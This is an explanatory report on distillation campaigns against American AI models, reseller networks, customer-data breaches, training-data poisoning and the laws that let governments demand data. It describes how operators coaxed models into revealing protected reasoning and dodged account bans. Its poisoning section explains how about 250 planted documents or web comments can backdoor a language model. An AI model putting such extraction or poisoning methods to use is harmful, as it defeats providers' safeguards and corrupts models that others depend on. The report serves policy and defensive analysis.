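Distillation does not transfer the teacher model's weights, so the student model's owner still cannot run Claude or GPT. The student has its own weights and may differ from the teacher in size and design. The Straits Times notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Developers also have to start again whenever the teacher improves. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, the Chinese developer redirected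 nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

However, the student can learn more than the prompts cover. Anthropic's own research found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the recorded exchanges contain little about either, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. Distillation copies the teacher's skills but not its safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stressing this danger, but it is plausible because many of those safeguards are filters and account checks outside the model.

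### Why the working is worth more than the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply. For a maths problem, the reasoning shows which approaches the model tried and how it found a mistake. A student model trained only on the final answer, which may be a single number, learns little about how to solve the next problem. Anthropic calls these reasoning transcripts the most valuable data for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

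Providers therefore hide the full reasoning. Claude gives the customer a summary of it. OpenAI sends the customer's software the reasoning in an encrypted block, which the customer is not supposed to be able to read. The software returns the block with the next request so that OpenAI does not have to store it, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains.

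Distillers have tried to get round this by making the model reveal what the provider withheld. One unnamed company tested more than 12,000 requests on Claude, each with a different technique. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, and the company built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a separate campaign in which operators manipulated OpenAI's models into writing out protected reasoning, without breaking any encryption or entering a database.

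Outside researchers confirmed the weakness in July 2026 by recovering hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After they warned the three companies, they could no longer recover it.

### Resellers and false accounts

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but a grey market supplies the many people there who still want it. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) draws on a profile of this market by Zilan Qian. Some suppliers open accounts in bulk, while others provide foreign phone numbers or take payment through Chinese apps. If an AI provider asks for identity papers, intermediaries forge them, and some agents travel to poor countries to recruit people for live face checks.

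Customers usually reach the model through a "transfer station", a proxy service that passes their requests on and hides where they came from. AI companies use these services, and so do professors, students and programmers. Users can pay 70 to 90% less than the official price. The resellers save money by collecting free sign-up credits and splitting one subscription among several people. Some charge for a frontier model and secretly supply a cheaper one. Resellers can also sell the logs of their customers' conversations to companies that want training data.

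A developer who buys those logs can distil a model without sending it any prompts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax ran the service to collect conversations.

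Banning accounts one at a time does little against these networks. One of them managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. New accounts replaced banned ones within hours, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. A regional block also has the unwanted effect of pushing ordinary users towards middlemen who hide the users' identities and keep their conversations. Lifting the block would not necessarily end illicit distillation, because a competitor would still have reason to hide it.

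### How providers notice

A single distillation prompt can look harmless. One of Anthropic's examples asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and give complete, transparent reasoning, which any business might want. A distillation campaign becomes visible only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

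Payment records and timing help connect the accounts. In DeepSeek's earlier campaign, Anthropic found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which tells providers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for single subscriptions that consume as much as a whole company. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from the advisory, including accounts that run day and night without the breaks people take.

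Honest customers can trigger some of these alarms, for example by running AI agents all night or having employees share a payment card. Providers therefore combine several signals before they ban anyone, and can ask users they suspect to prove their identity.

Identifying who is behind the accounts takes different evidence. Anthropic compared internet addresses and other details attached to requests, and says some matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with that company's published product plans. Shared proxies make identification harder. Some accounts that Anthropic tied to Alibaba turned out to carry requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well.

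### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The table gives the much larger totals that Anthropic published in September, with a daily average calculated from them.

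| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

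Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Anthropic says Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

The totals are a poor measure of how much any student model learned. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Moonshot's total includes Claude's answers to Moonshot's own customers. Adding the 151 million to the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in a June letter to American lawmakers could count some exchanges twice, because the two periods overlap.

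In their advisory of 8 September, the three agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Anthropic's reports name all of these companies except StepFun, and also name Xiaomi and SenseTime.

Government backing gives the accusation more weight, but parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period had ended and months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have got the end date wrong. They also count GPT-oss-20b among the models that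 Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI released it as an open-weight model. These errors don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the details.

OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September. It had first noticed a small number of suspicious requests on 1 July, which grew to 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. That is an average of only four prompts per user, which suggests that the operators were spreading requests across many accounts to avoid attention. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by the time it shut the campaign down on 28 July. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it did not know whether all of it was connected.

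Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot and declined to give more information "for security reasons". OpenAI also did not say how many of the attempts succeeded. Earlier the same month, Anthropic published an account of Moonshot using a similar trick on Claude. Two companies reporting the same culprit is better evidence than one, but both compete with Moonshot and neither has opened its records to outsiders. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation.

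The Chinese government rejects the accusations more broadly. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's foreign ministry called this slander, according to the news site 4o4-ai, which cites Ars Technica. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who calls distillation a widely used technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

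Tian is right that the technique is standard, and distillation is not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models, but breaking that rule is primarily a breach of contract, and no court has ruled on the 2026 campaigns. The American case is stronger on how the companies allegedly got access, because using stolen credit cards, stolen keys and false identities would be wrong whatever they did with the answers. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to The Straits Times. They made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

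### Customers whose conversations went to Claude

Some of the material allegedly came from people who had never chosen to use Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. Over one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot then saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training.

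DeepSeek allegedly did much the same with selected customers who reached its models through programming tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi instead answered customers with its own MiMo models, saved the conversations, and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Many of the conversations came through routing services, which let programmers switch between companies' models and are popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one model partly to collect more conversations.

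The forwarded requests contained sensitive data that users would not knowingly have sent to an American competitor. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned enterprise exposed internal code and working passwords from several companies. Someone handling data for an agency of Russia's defence ministry revealed credentials for a government database. Another user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about one person's movements in Chengdu. Xiaomi's traffic included names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages, though Anthropic found no indication that it exposed Americans' data.

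Anthropic can see the requests that reached its servers, but it has to infer or test what Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers saw. Even so, the contents of those requests are hard to explain if the companies were only sending prompts they had written for training.

If the account is correct, a Kimi customer's confidential question went from Moonshot through a network of fraudulent accounts to Anthropic, although the customer had agreed to deal only with Moonshot. The proxy operator may have kept a copy to sell. Anthropic's investigators read some of the material and published descriptions of it, and the company shares intelligence from its investigations with authorities. A Chinese or Russian official who chose a Chinese model to keep secrets from the United States would have sent them to an American company.

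A customer whose supplier secretly forwards requests cannot take back the conversation, especially once a developer has trained a model on it. The supplier's promises about where it stores data are of little help. Anthropic says the practice probably breaks privacy laws and the companies' own terms, but a customer would find it difficult to notice, let alone prove. Customers can avoid this particular danger by running an open-weight model such as Kimi on their own machines.

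### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The three agencies call distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. They also say DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained from American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

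No public evidence settles how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector as a whole. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the American disclosures do not measure this. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and compare the two versions. Only the Chinese companies could do that with their own models, and they have little reason to publish the results.

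The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 only in June 2026, and by July Moonshot was already denying that K3 came from distillation. Fable's answers can therefore have shaped only the last few weeks of K3's development. Those weeks may have mattered a lot, since developers usually train on recorded answers near the end, but Moonshot must already have had a strong model to improve. CyberScoop quotes Moonshot as saying that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

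Calling distillation the "main reason" is probably an overstatement, or at least more than anyone has shown. Distillation is a cheap way to add skills to a capable model, and the scale of the alleged campaigns suggests that the companies thought it was worth considerable effort. But it doesn't supply the chips, engineers or basic training needed to produce such a model. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too heavily on the method could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's next breakthrough.

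How much Chinese developers rely on distillation matters for American policy because the US government restricts chip sales to slow them down. If they advance mainly by distilling, they are getting around the restrictions through the API. Anthropic, which supports the restrictions, argues that distillation at scale also requires advanced chips and is therefore another reason to limit them. If the developers advance mainly through their own engineering, blocking distillation will slow them less than the government hopes.

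### Can providers stop it?

Uren doubts that the American government can do much about the resellers. He argues that the grey market is profitable and has many kinds of customers, so it will adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban. He thinks punishing particular companies is more promising, but that the American government is unlikely to risk its wider relations with China to do it.

Providers can also make their models' answers less useful to a distiller. The three agencies advise them to alter responses subtly when they suspect distillation, for example by limiting the depth of reasoning or varying the style. Help Net Security reports that the advisory also suggests moving suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them.

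Three months earlier, Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that altered its answers to suspected distillation requests. Researchers objected that this could distort their tests of the model, according to WinBuzzer (2026), and Anthropic apologised and switched to openly passing such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them. It said it had hidden the safeguards so that it could launch quickly with few false alarms, and now called that "the wrong tradeoff".

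Secret alterations are also risky when companies forward their customers' requests to Claude. The spoiled answer may go to an engineer who thinks they are using Kimi and doesn't know that Claude, or a dispute about distillation, is involved.

In October Anthropic reported much better results from protecting the reasoning itself. It restricted the movement of reasoning data between accounts, added a two-stage filter for extraction attempts, and began charging for some of the requests it blocked. Early evidence suggested that these methods cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the filter wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate traffic. If that rate applies to individual requests, the filter could still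 wrongly flag up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests.

The reduction is large, but it may still leave distillers with plenty of data. Applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, it would leave between 1.5 million and 15 million, while the Shanghai researchers used fewer than 11,000 examples. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure measures reasoning, not whole exchanges. The figure is also Anthropic's own estimate and cannot include distillers the company fails to recognise. Anthropic admits it does not know how long the defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

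Honest customers may also have to pay for requests that the filter blocks by mistake, and several developers have had to rework their software to fit the new rules. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, a loss of revenue that a smaller company might not be able to afford.

Uren's pessimism and Anthropic's results are compatible. The students and programmers who keep the resellers in business mostly want working answers and don't need the hidden reasoning. The resale trade can therefore continue even as the logs it produces become less useful for training.

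Distillers can also turn to a less protected model. Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable 5 and moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because its staff judged that those models had weaker safeguards. In October The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models after Anthropic tightened its defences. That claim rests largely on anonymous sources, and nobody has published logs or training data to support it, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

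American developers now share information about such campaigns through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. A distiller blocked by a developer can try the same model through a cloud company that resells it, so developers also depend on those companies' protections. OpenAI said in September that it still had to make sure the versions its partners host have the same protections as its own.

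## What puts training data and customer data at risk?

People can steal or alter the data that goes into a model, from commissioned training material to customers' questions, and governments can lawfully demand it. These threats are separate from distillation, which copies a model's outputs. Good passwords help against thieves, but they don't stop a company from collecting false material itself. A company also usually has to obey a valid court order, however secure its servers are.

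### The Mercor breach

Mercor, a start-up in San Francisco, recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to produce training data for AI models. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In March 2026, intruders got into its systems through two pieces of free third-party software.

The first was Trivy, a program that checks code for security flaws, which a criminal group called TeamPCP had tampered with. The developers of LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting applications to AI services, ran Trivy as a routine check and used whatever version was current. According to *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the tampered scanner could read the long-lived passwords for publishing new versions of LiteLLM because they were stored in the same computing environment. On 24 March the attackers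 used those passwords to publish two malicious versions, which stayed online for about 40 minutes.

The malicious versions searched any computer that installed them for passwords and keys, and sent what they found to the attackers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at 97 million a month. That is roughly 90,000 in 40 minutes, although some would have been older, clean versions. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The malware gave an intruder access to some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March, according to the *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the company sent to the people whose details the intruder took.

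The extortion gang Lapsus$ later claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the gang published samples that appeared to include workplace messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claims. The Next Web's summary of court filings and the hackers' statements lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents.

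According to one lawsuit, the Mercor breach exposed more than 40,000 people, while Mercor (2026) says it affected the sensitive information of "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. Both could be true, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million. Contractors had filed at least seven class actions by late April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The contractors allege that the stolen material included facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims.

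AI developers also had to worry that their methods had been stolen, because Mercor may know how several competing laboratories choose their data and want answers graded. Meta paused its work with Mercor, OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, and Anthropic made no public comment. Nobody has publicly established whether the thieves obtained any laboratory's methods. Mercor says the effect on customers' information was very limited because many customers have the work done on their own platforms.

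Accounts differ on how Mercor's customers responded to the breach. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta ended the relationship after a security review, while Mercor said in June that all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it. Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier laboratory. The breach did little visible damage to the company's standing with investors. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that by July Mercor was in early talks to raise money at twice its valuation of the previous October.

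Mercor is far from any front line, and nobody has publicly tied the theft to a state. But The Next Web reports that Lapsus$ began auctioning the data, and a government can bid through a middleman as easily as a criminal can. Recorded interviews and identity documents would also help North Korean workers who apply for remote jobs under other people's names.

### Why contractors are easier to rob

A developer can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers and give very few employees access, but everyone who uses a marking scheme has to read it. Data contractors therefore have to show sensitive material to large, changing groups of temporary workers, many of whom work from home. They also collect a good deal of material about the workers, including identity papers and interview recordings, to verify their identities.

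Contractors can also grow faster than their security. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in about six months of 2025. Since the breach it has audited all the outside software it depends on, begun replacing its passwords and keys regularly, and added round-the-clock monitoring. Mercor presents these as improvements to existing protections, but a leading AI developer would expect to have several of them in place already.

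A developer pays for its own security and benefits from it directly. It has less incentive to make sure its contractors are secure, because part of the benefit goes to customers who may never ask about it.

In a contested region, the contractor may be the only part of the business the local government can reach. For example, a developer that wants recordings of a regional dialect might hire a local firm, which might pass some of the work to another. The police could visit either firm without the developer hearing about it. The developer can limit how much data contractors could lose by having them work on its own platform, or by splitting a project so that no contractor sees all of it. Both measures make the work slower and more expensive.

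Developers sometimes protect data no better than their suppliers do. In April 2026 Meta began recording the keystrokes, mouse movements and screens of its American employees to teach AI systems how people use computers. In June staff discovered that everyone at the company could access the records, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Halts Employee Tracking Initiative MCI Amid Privacy Breach* (2026). Engineers issued a fix within four hours, but four days later another engineer warned that the databases were still exposed, and Meta suspended the programme. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly looked at the data.

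### Customer conversations left in the open

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz tested DeepSeek's security by examining about 30 of its public internet addresses. Within minutes they found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January onwards, including users' chats in plain text and the secret keys that DeepSeek's services used.

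The database also gave visitors full control, so an intruder could have changed or deleted records as well as copying them. Wiz says an attacker might also have been able to retrieve passwords and files from the server, depending on the server's settings, but its researchers did not try. They told DeepSeek, which quickly closed the database. The fault Wiz described was simple and serious, though Wiz had good reason to publicise it because it sells protection against this sort of mistake.

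Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether someone else found the exposed database first. Many foreign users worried at the time about what the Chinese state might do with their conversations, and several governments banned the app. During those weeks, however, any intelligence service or amateur who found the database could read users' chats.

Customer data may also be held by suppliers the customer has never heard of. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that in October 2026 an intruder used stolen credentials to reach images of Uber drivers' licences held by Fireworks AI, a Californian AI company that worked for Uber. The driver who brought the case says he had uploaded his licence to Uber to prove his identity. These are allegations, but the supply chain they describe is common. A company can choose its AI supplier carefully and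 still know little about where that supplier stores its files and who can access them.

### How poisoning works

Developers train models on billions of web pages that they have not read, so an attacker can damage a model without stealing anything, by publishing pages designed to teach it something harmful. This is known as data poisoning. The attacker may want to change what the model generally says about a subject, or to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger word or phrase. Backdoors are hard to find by testing because the testers do not know the trigger.

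*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data. If that were true, larger models would be safer, because they learn from more text and the attacker would have to write more of it. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions conducted the study.

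Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers trained every combination three times, in case a single result was a fluke.

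The poisoning attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The team measured the effect by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled writing, and the poisoned models' scores rose by more than 200.

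Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean data they are trained on. They found a similar pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The backdoor made a model answer harmful questions it would otherwise have refused. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and the researchers note that an adversary could infiltrate them, though this kind of attack has been studied less. A government that can place an employee in a local data firm might find that easier than filling the web with poisoned pages.

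Producing gibberish on command is fairly harmless, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with frontier models, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak secrets or write insecure code. In a separate test with a different backdoor, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

The researchers put the poison directly into the training data, which a real attacker usually cannot do. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many comments posted under web pages would reach training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid cluttering real sites, they planted their comments in saved copies. About 72% of the planted comments remained after software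 extracted the page's text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters developers use to remove junk.

Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of about 0.13%, or one page in 750. An attacker would have to try around 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. That would be a lot of work for a person, but it is feasible for automated accounts, which propagandists already use.

The effect on a finished model was weaker. Graf and colleagues trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models came to prefer that company. After the researchers trained them to follow instructions, the smallest model kept about 40% of that bias, while larger ones kept less than 15%. But developers can't rely on later training to remove poisoned behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites experiments in which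 such behaviour survived later training.

Some developers have an AI model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed crude attacks such as strings of nonsense but kept about two-thirds of the slanted claims. Well-written false claims are harder to filter out because they look like useful text.

### Has a state poisoned a commercial model?

Nobody has publicly shown that a government altered a commercial AI model by poisoning its training data. The closest case is Pravda, a Russian network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe, which the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. Investigators later found that the network had published over 3.6 million articles that year. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model built for European languages, they concluded that the network's main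 aim was apparently to flood AI training data, since its sites seemed to make little effort to attract human readers.

That is decent evidence of intent, but it does not show that the effort worked. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims about a third of the time. A study published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review found them in only about 5% of answers, mainly on obscure questions that reliable sources had barely covered. Chatbots can also search the web while answering, so one that repeats a Pravda story may have found it there rather than in its training data.

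Governments can shape a model without attacking it, through the state media in its training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles and uses it to estimate how much of this material appears in web training data. State media makes up as much as 17.8% of the data in Uyghur, the language of a people whom China has detained in large numbers. A developer that collects all the Uyghur text it can find will therefore get a lot of official opinion, most of it presumably Chinese.

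This matters most to companies entering regions where two governments dispute the facts. For example, Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposite positions on Crimea, and Russia's English-language outlets cover a far wider range of world affairs than Ukraine's. The developers of TildeOpen responded by excluding the Pravda sites and others under EU sanctions, and by filtering Russian-language material by topic. Such filters also involve political judgements, so a company that sells on both sides of a dispute will have trouble choosing filters that neither government objects to.

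### What governments can lawfully demand

Three laws often come up when companies discuss who might read their data. One is China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they know of it secret. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. Anyone who obstructs their work faces up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

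The duty covers private and state-owned companies, and it would normally cover a foreign AI company's Chinese subsidiary because the subsidiary is a Chinese legal entity. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and lawful interests. But the law does not require a court order, and it gives companies no clear way to challenge a request in court.

Lawyers disagree about how far Article 7 reaches, particularly whether it covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. China's foreign ministry said in 2023 that the government had never asked companies to provide data held abroad in violation of local laws, and never would. Jeremy Daum, an American scholar who runs a project translating Chinese law, thinks critics read too much into the article. He also thinks its wording matters less than they suppose, because Chinese authorities face few effective restraints whatever it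 says. His second point seems more useful to a company deciding where to store its data.

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is more specific. Article 35 requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must first go through "strict approval procedures", which again need not involve a court. Article 36 forbids anyone in mainland China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official permission. Companies that break this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases, and may lose their business licence.

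A secret government request for user data would leave little public trace. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but did not publish the evidence.

The United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, after Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The law requires communications and cloud-computing providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. It therefore applies to data on an American company's servers in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi, and can apply to a foreign company that does enough business in America. It probably covers most AI services that process customer data online.

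The Act gives investigators no general right to search through people's data. To read the contents of messages, they normally need a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause of a crime, and the provider can challenge the warrant. This is a real difference from the Chinese laws. But under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American agencies have collected the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers without a separate warrant for each person.

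These laws can make it impossible for a company to obey both countries. Suppose an American AI developer stores customer conversations in Shanghai, and an American judge issues a warrant for them. If the company controls the data, the CLOUD Act requires it to comply, but doing so without Beijing's permission breaks China's Data Security Law. The CLOUD Act has a special procedure for objecting that disclosure would break foreign law, but it applies only to countries that have signed an agreement with the United States. China has not signed one, though Britain and Australia have. The company could still ask the judge to weigh the conflict, but it might lose.

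Legal conflicts seem likely to multiply. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that the EU, the United States and China are developing incompatible rules for AI. They note that China extended the foreign reach of its Cybersecurity Law in January 2026.

### What data residency does and does not solve

Many governments and large customers try to protect data by requiring data residency, which means keeping it inside a given country. A hospital in Paris might require its AI supplier to store every conversation in France. This makes it easier for French regulators to inspect the servers and for French courts to enforce their orders. It also keeps the data out of buildings that foreign police could enter.

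It does much less about a foreign government with power over the supplier. In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval. Carniaux said under oath that he could not, but added that this had never happened. Such demands can also conflict with European law. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad unless an international agreement supports it.

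Employees can defeat a data residency rule by opening the data from another country. Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, mainly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely. TikTok had not shown that the data would be safe from Chinese laws, including the National Intelligence Law. TikTok said it had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European users' data, and it appealed. An AI company faces the same problem if it stores conversations in Europe but engineers in a rival state can open them.

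Customers can reduce the danger by asking the supplier to delete conversations quickly, since a government cannot obtain data that no longer exists. They can also keep the encryption keys themselves, so that the supplier cannot read the files it stores. This works well for storage, but a model has to process readable text to answer a question. The machine's operator may still be able to see that text unless the supplier uses confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep the data encrypted even from the operator.

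### Data embassies

A data embassy stores one country's data in another country while keeping it under the owner's law. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg under an agreement signed in 2017. It wanted copies of essential records, such as its population and land registers, to survive an invasion or a crippling cyberattack. Luxembourg agreed to treat the server rooms much like an embassy, so its officials cannot search or seize what is inside, or enter without Estonia's permission.

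Gulf states have since tried to turn the idea into a business. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers' data in its data centres remain subject to their home country's law. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law for "data embassies", aimed partly at AI. One version would serve foreign governments under a treaty, while another would let a private cloud company in Saudi Arabia host customers' data under the law of an approved foreign state. The idea appeals to Gulf states because they have land and energy to offer, but potential customers worry about their courts and police.

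For an AI company, a data embassy would mainly reduce the risk that the host government lawfully demands customers' conversations. This protection depends on the host keeping its promise. If soldiers or police entered the building, the foreign government could protest and perhaps bring a case, but the host would already have the data. Most AI companies also cannot create a full data embassy themselves, because two governments must first agree to it.

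An agreement between two governments does not bind a third. If an American cloud company ran a Saudi site under Greek law, for example, an American court could still order the company to produce data under its control. The guest country's authorities also keep their powers, so a customer who avoids one government's officials is still subject to another's. Diplomatic protection is a legal status and does not stop hackers, power cuts or missiles. The Iranian strikes that damaged Amazon's data centres in the Emirates would have done the same damage to servers with diplomatic protection.

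### Ukraine's Brave1 Dataroom

Ukraine has a similar problem with higher stakes. Its soldiers have recorded huge amounts of combat footage, which Ukrainian companies need to train the AI in their drones. Russia wants the footage too, and could steal it from many places if every developer had a copy.

Ukraine has responded with the Brave1 Dataroom, a controlled environment where companies can train and test models on military data. Ukraine's defence ministry built it with the digital ministry, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and the American software company Palantir, whose products it runs on. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access, according to the defence ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

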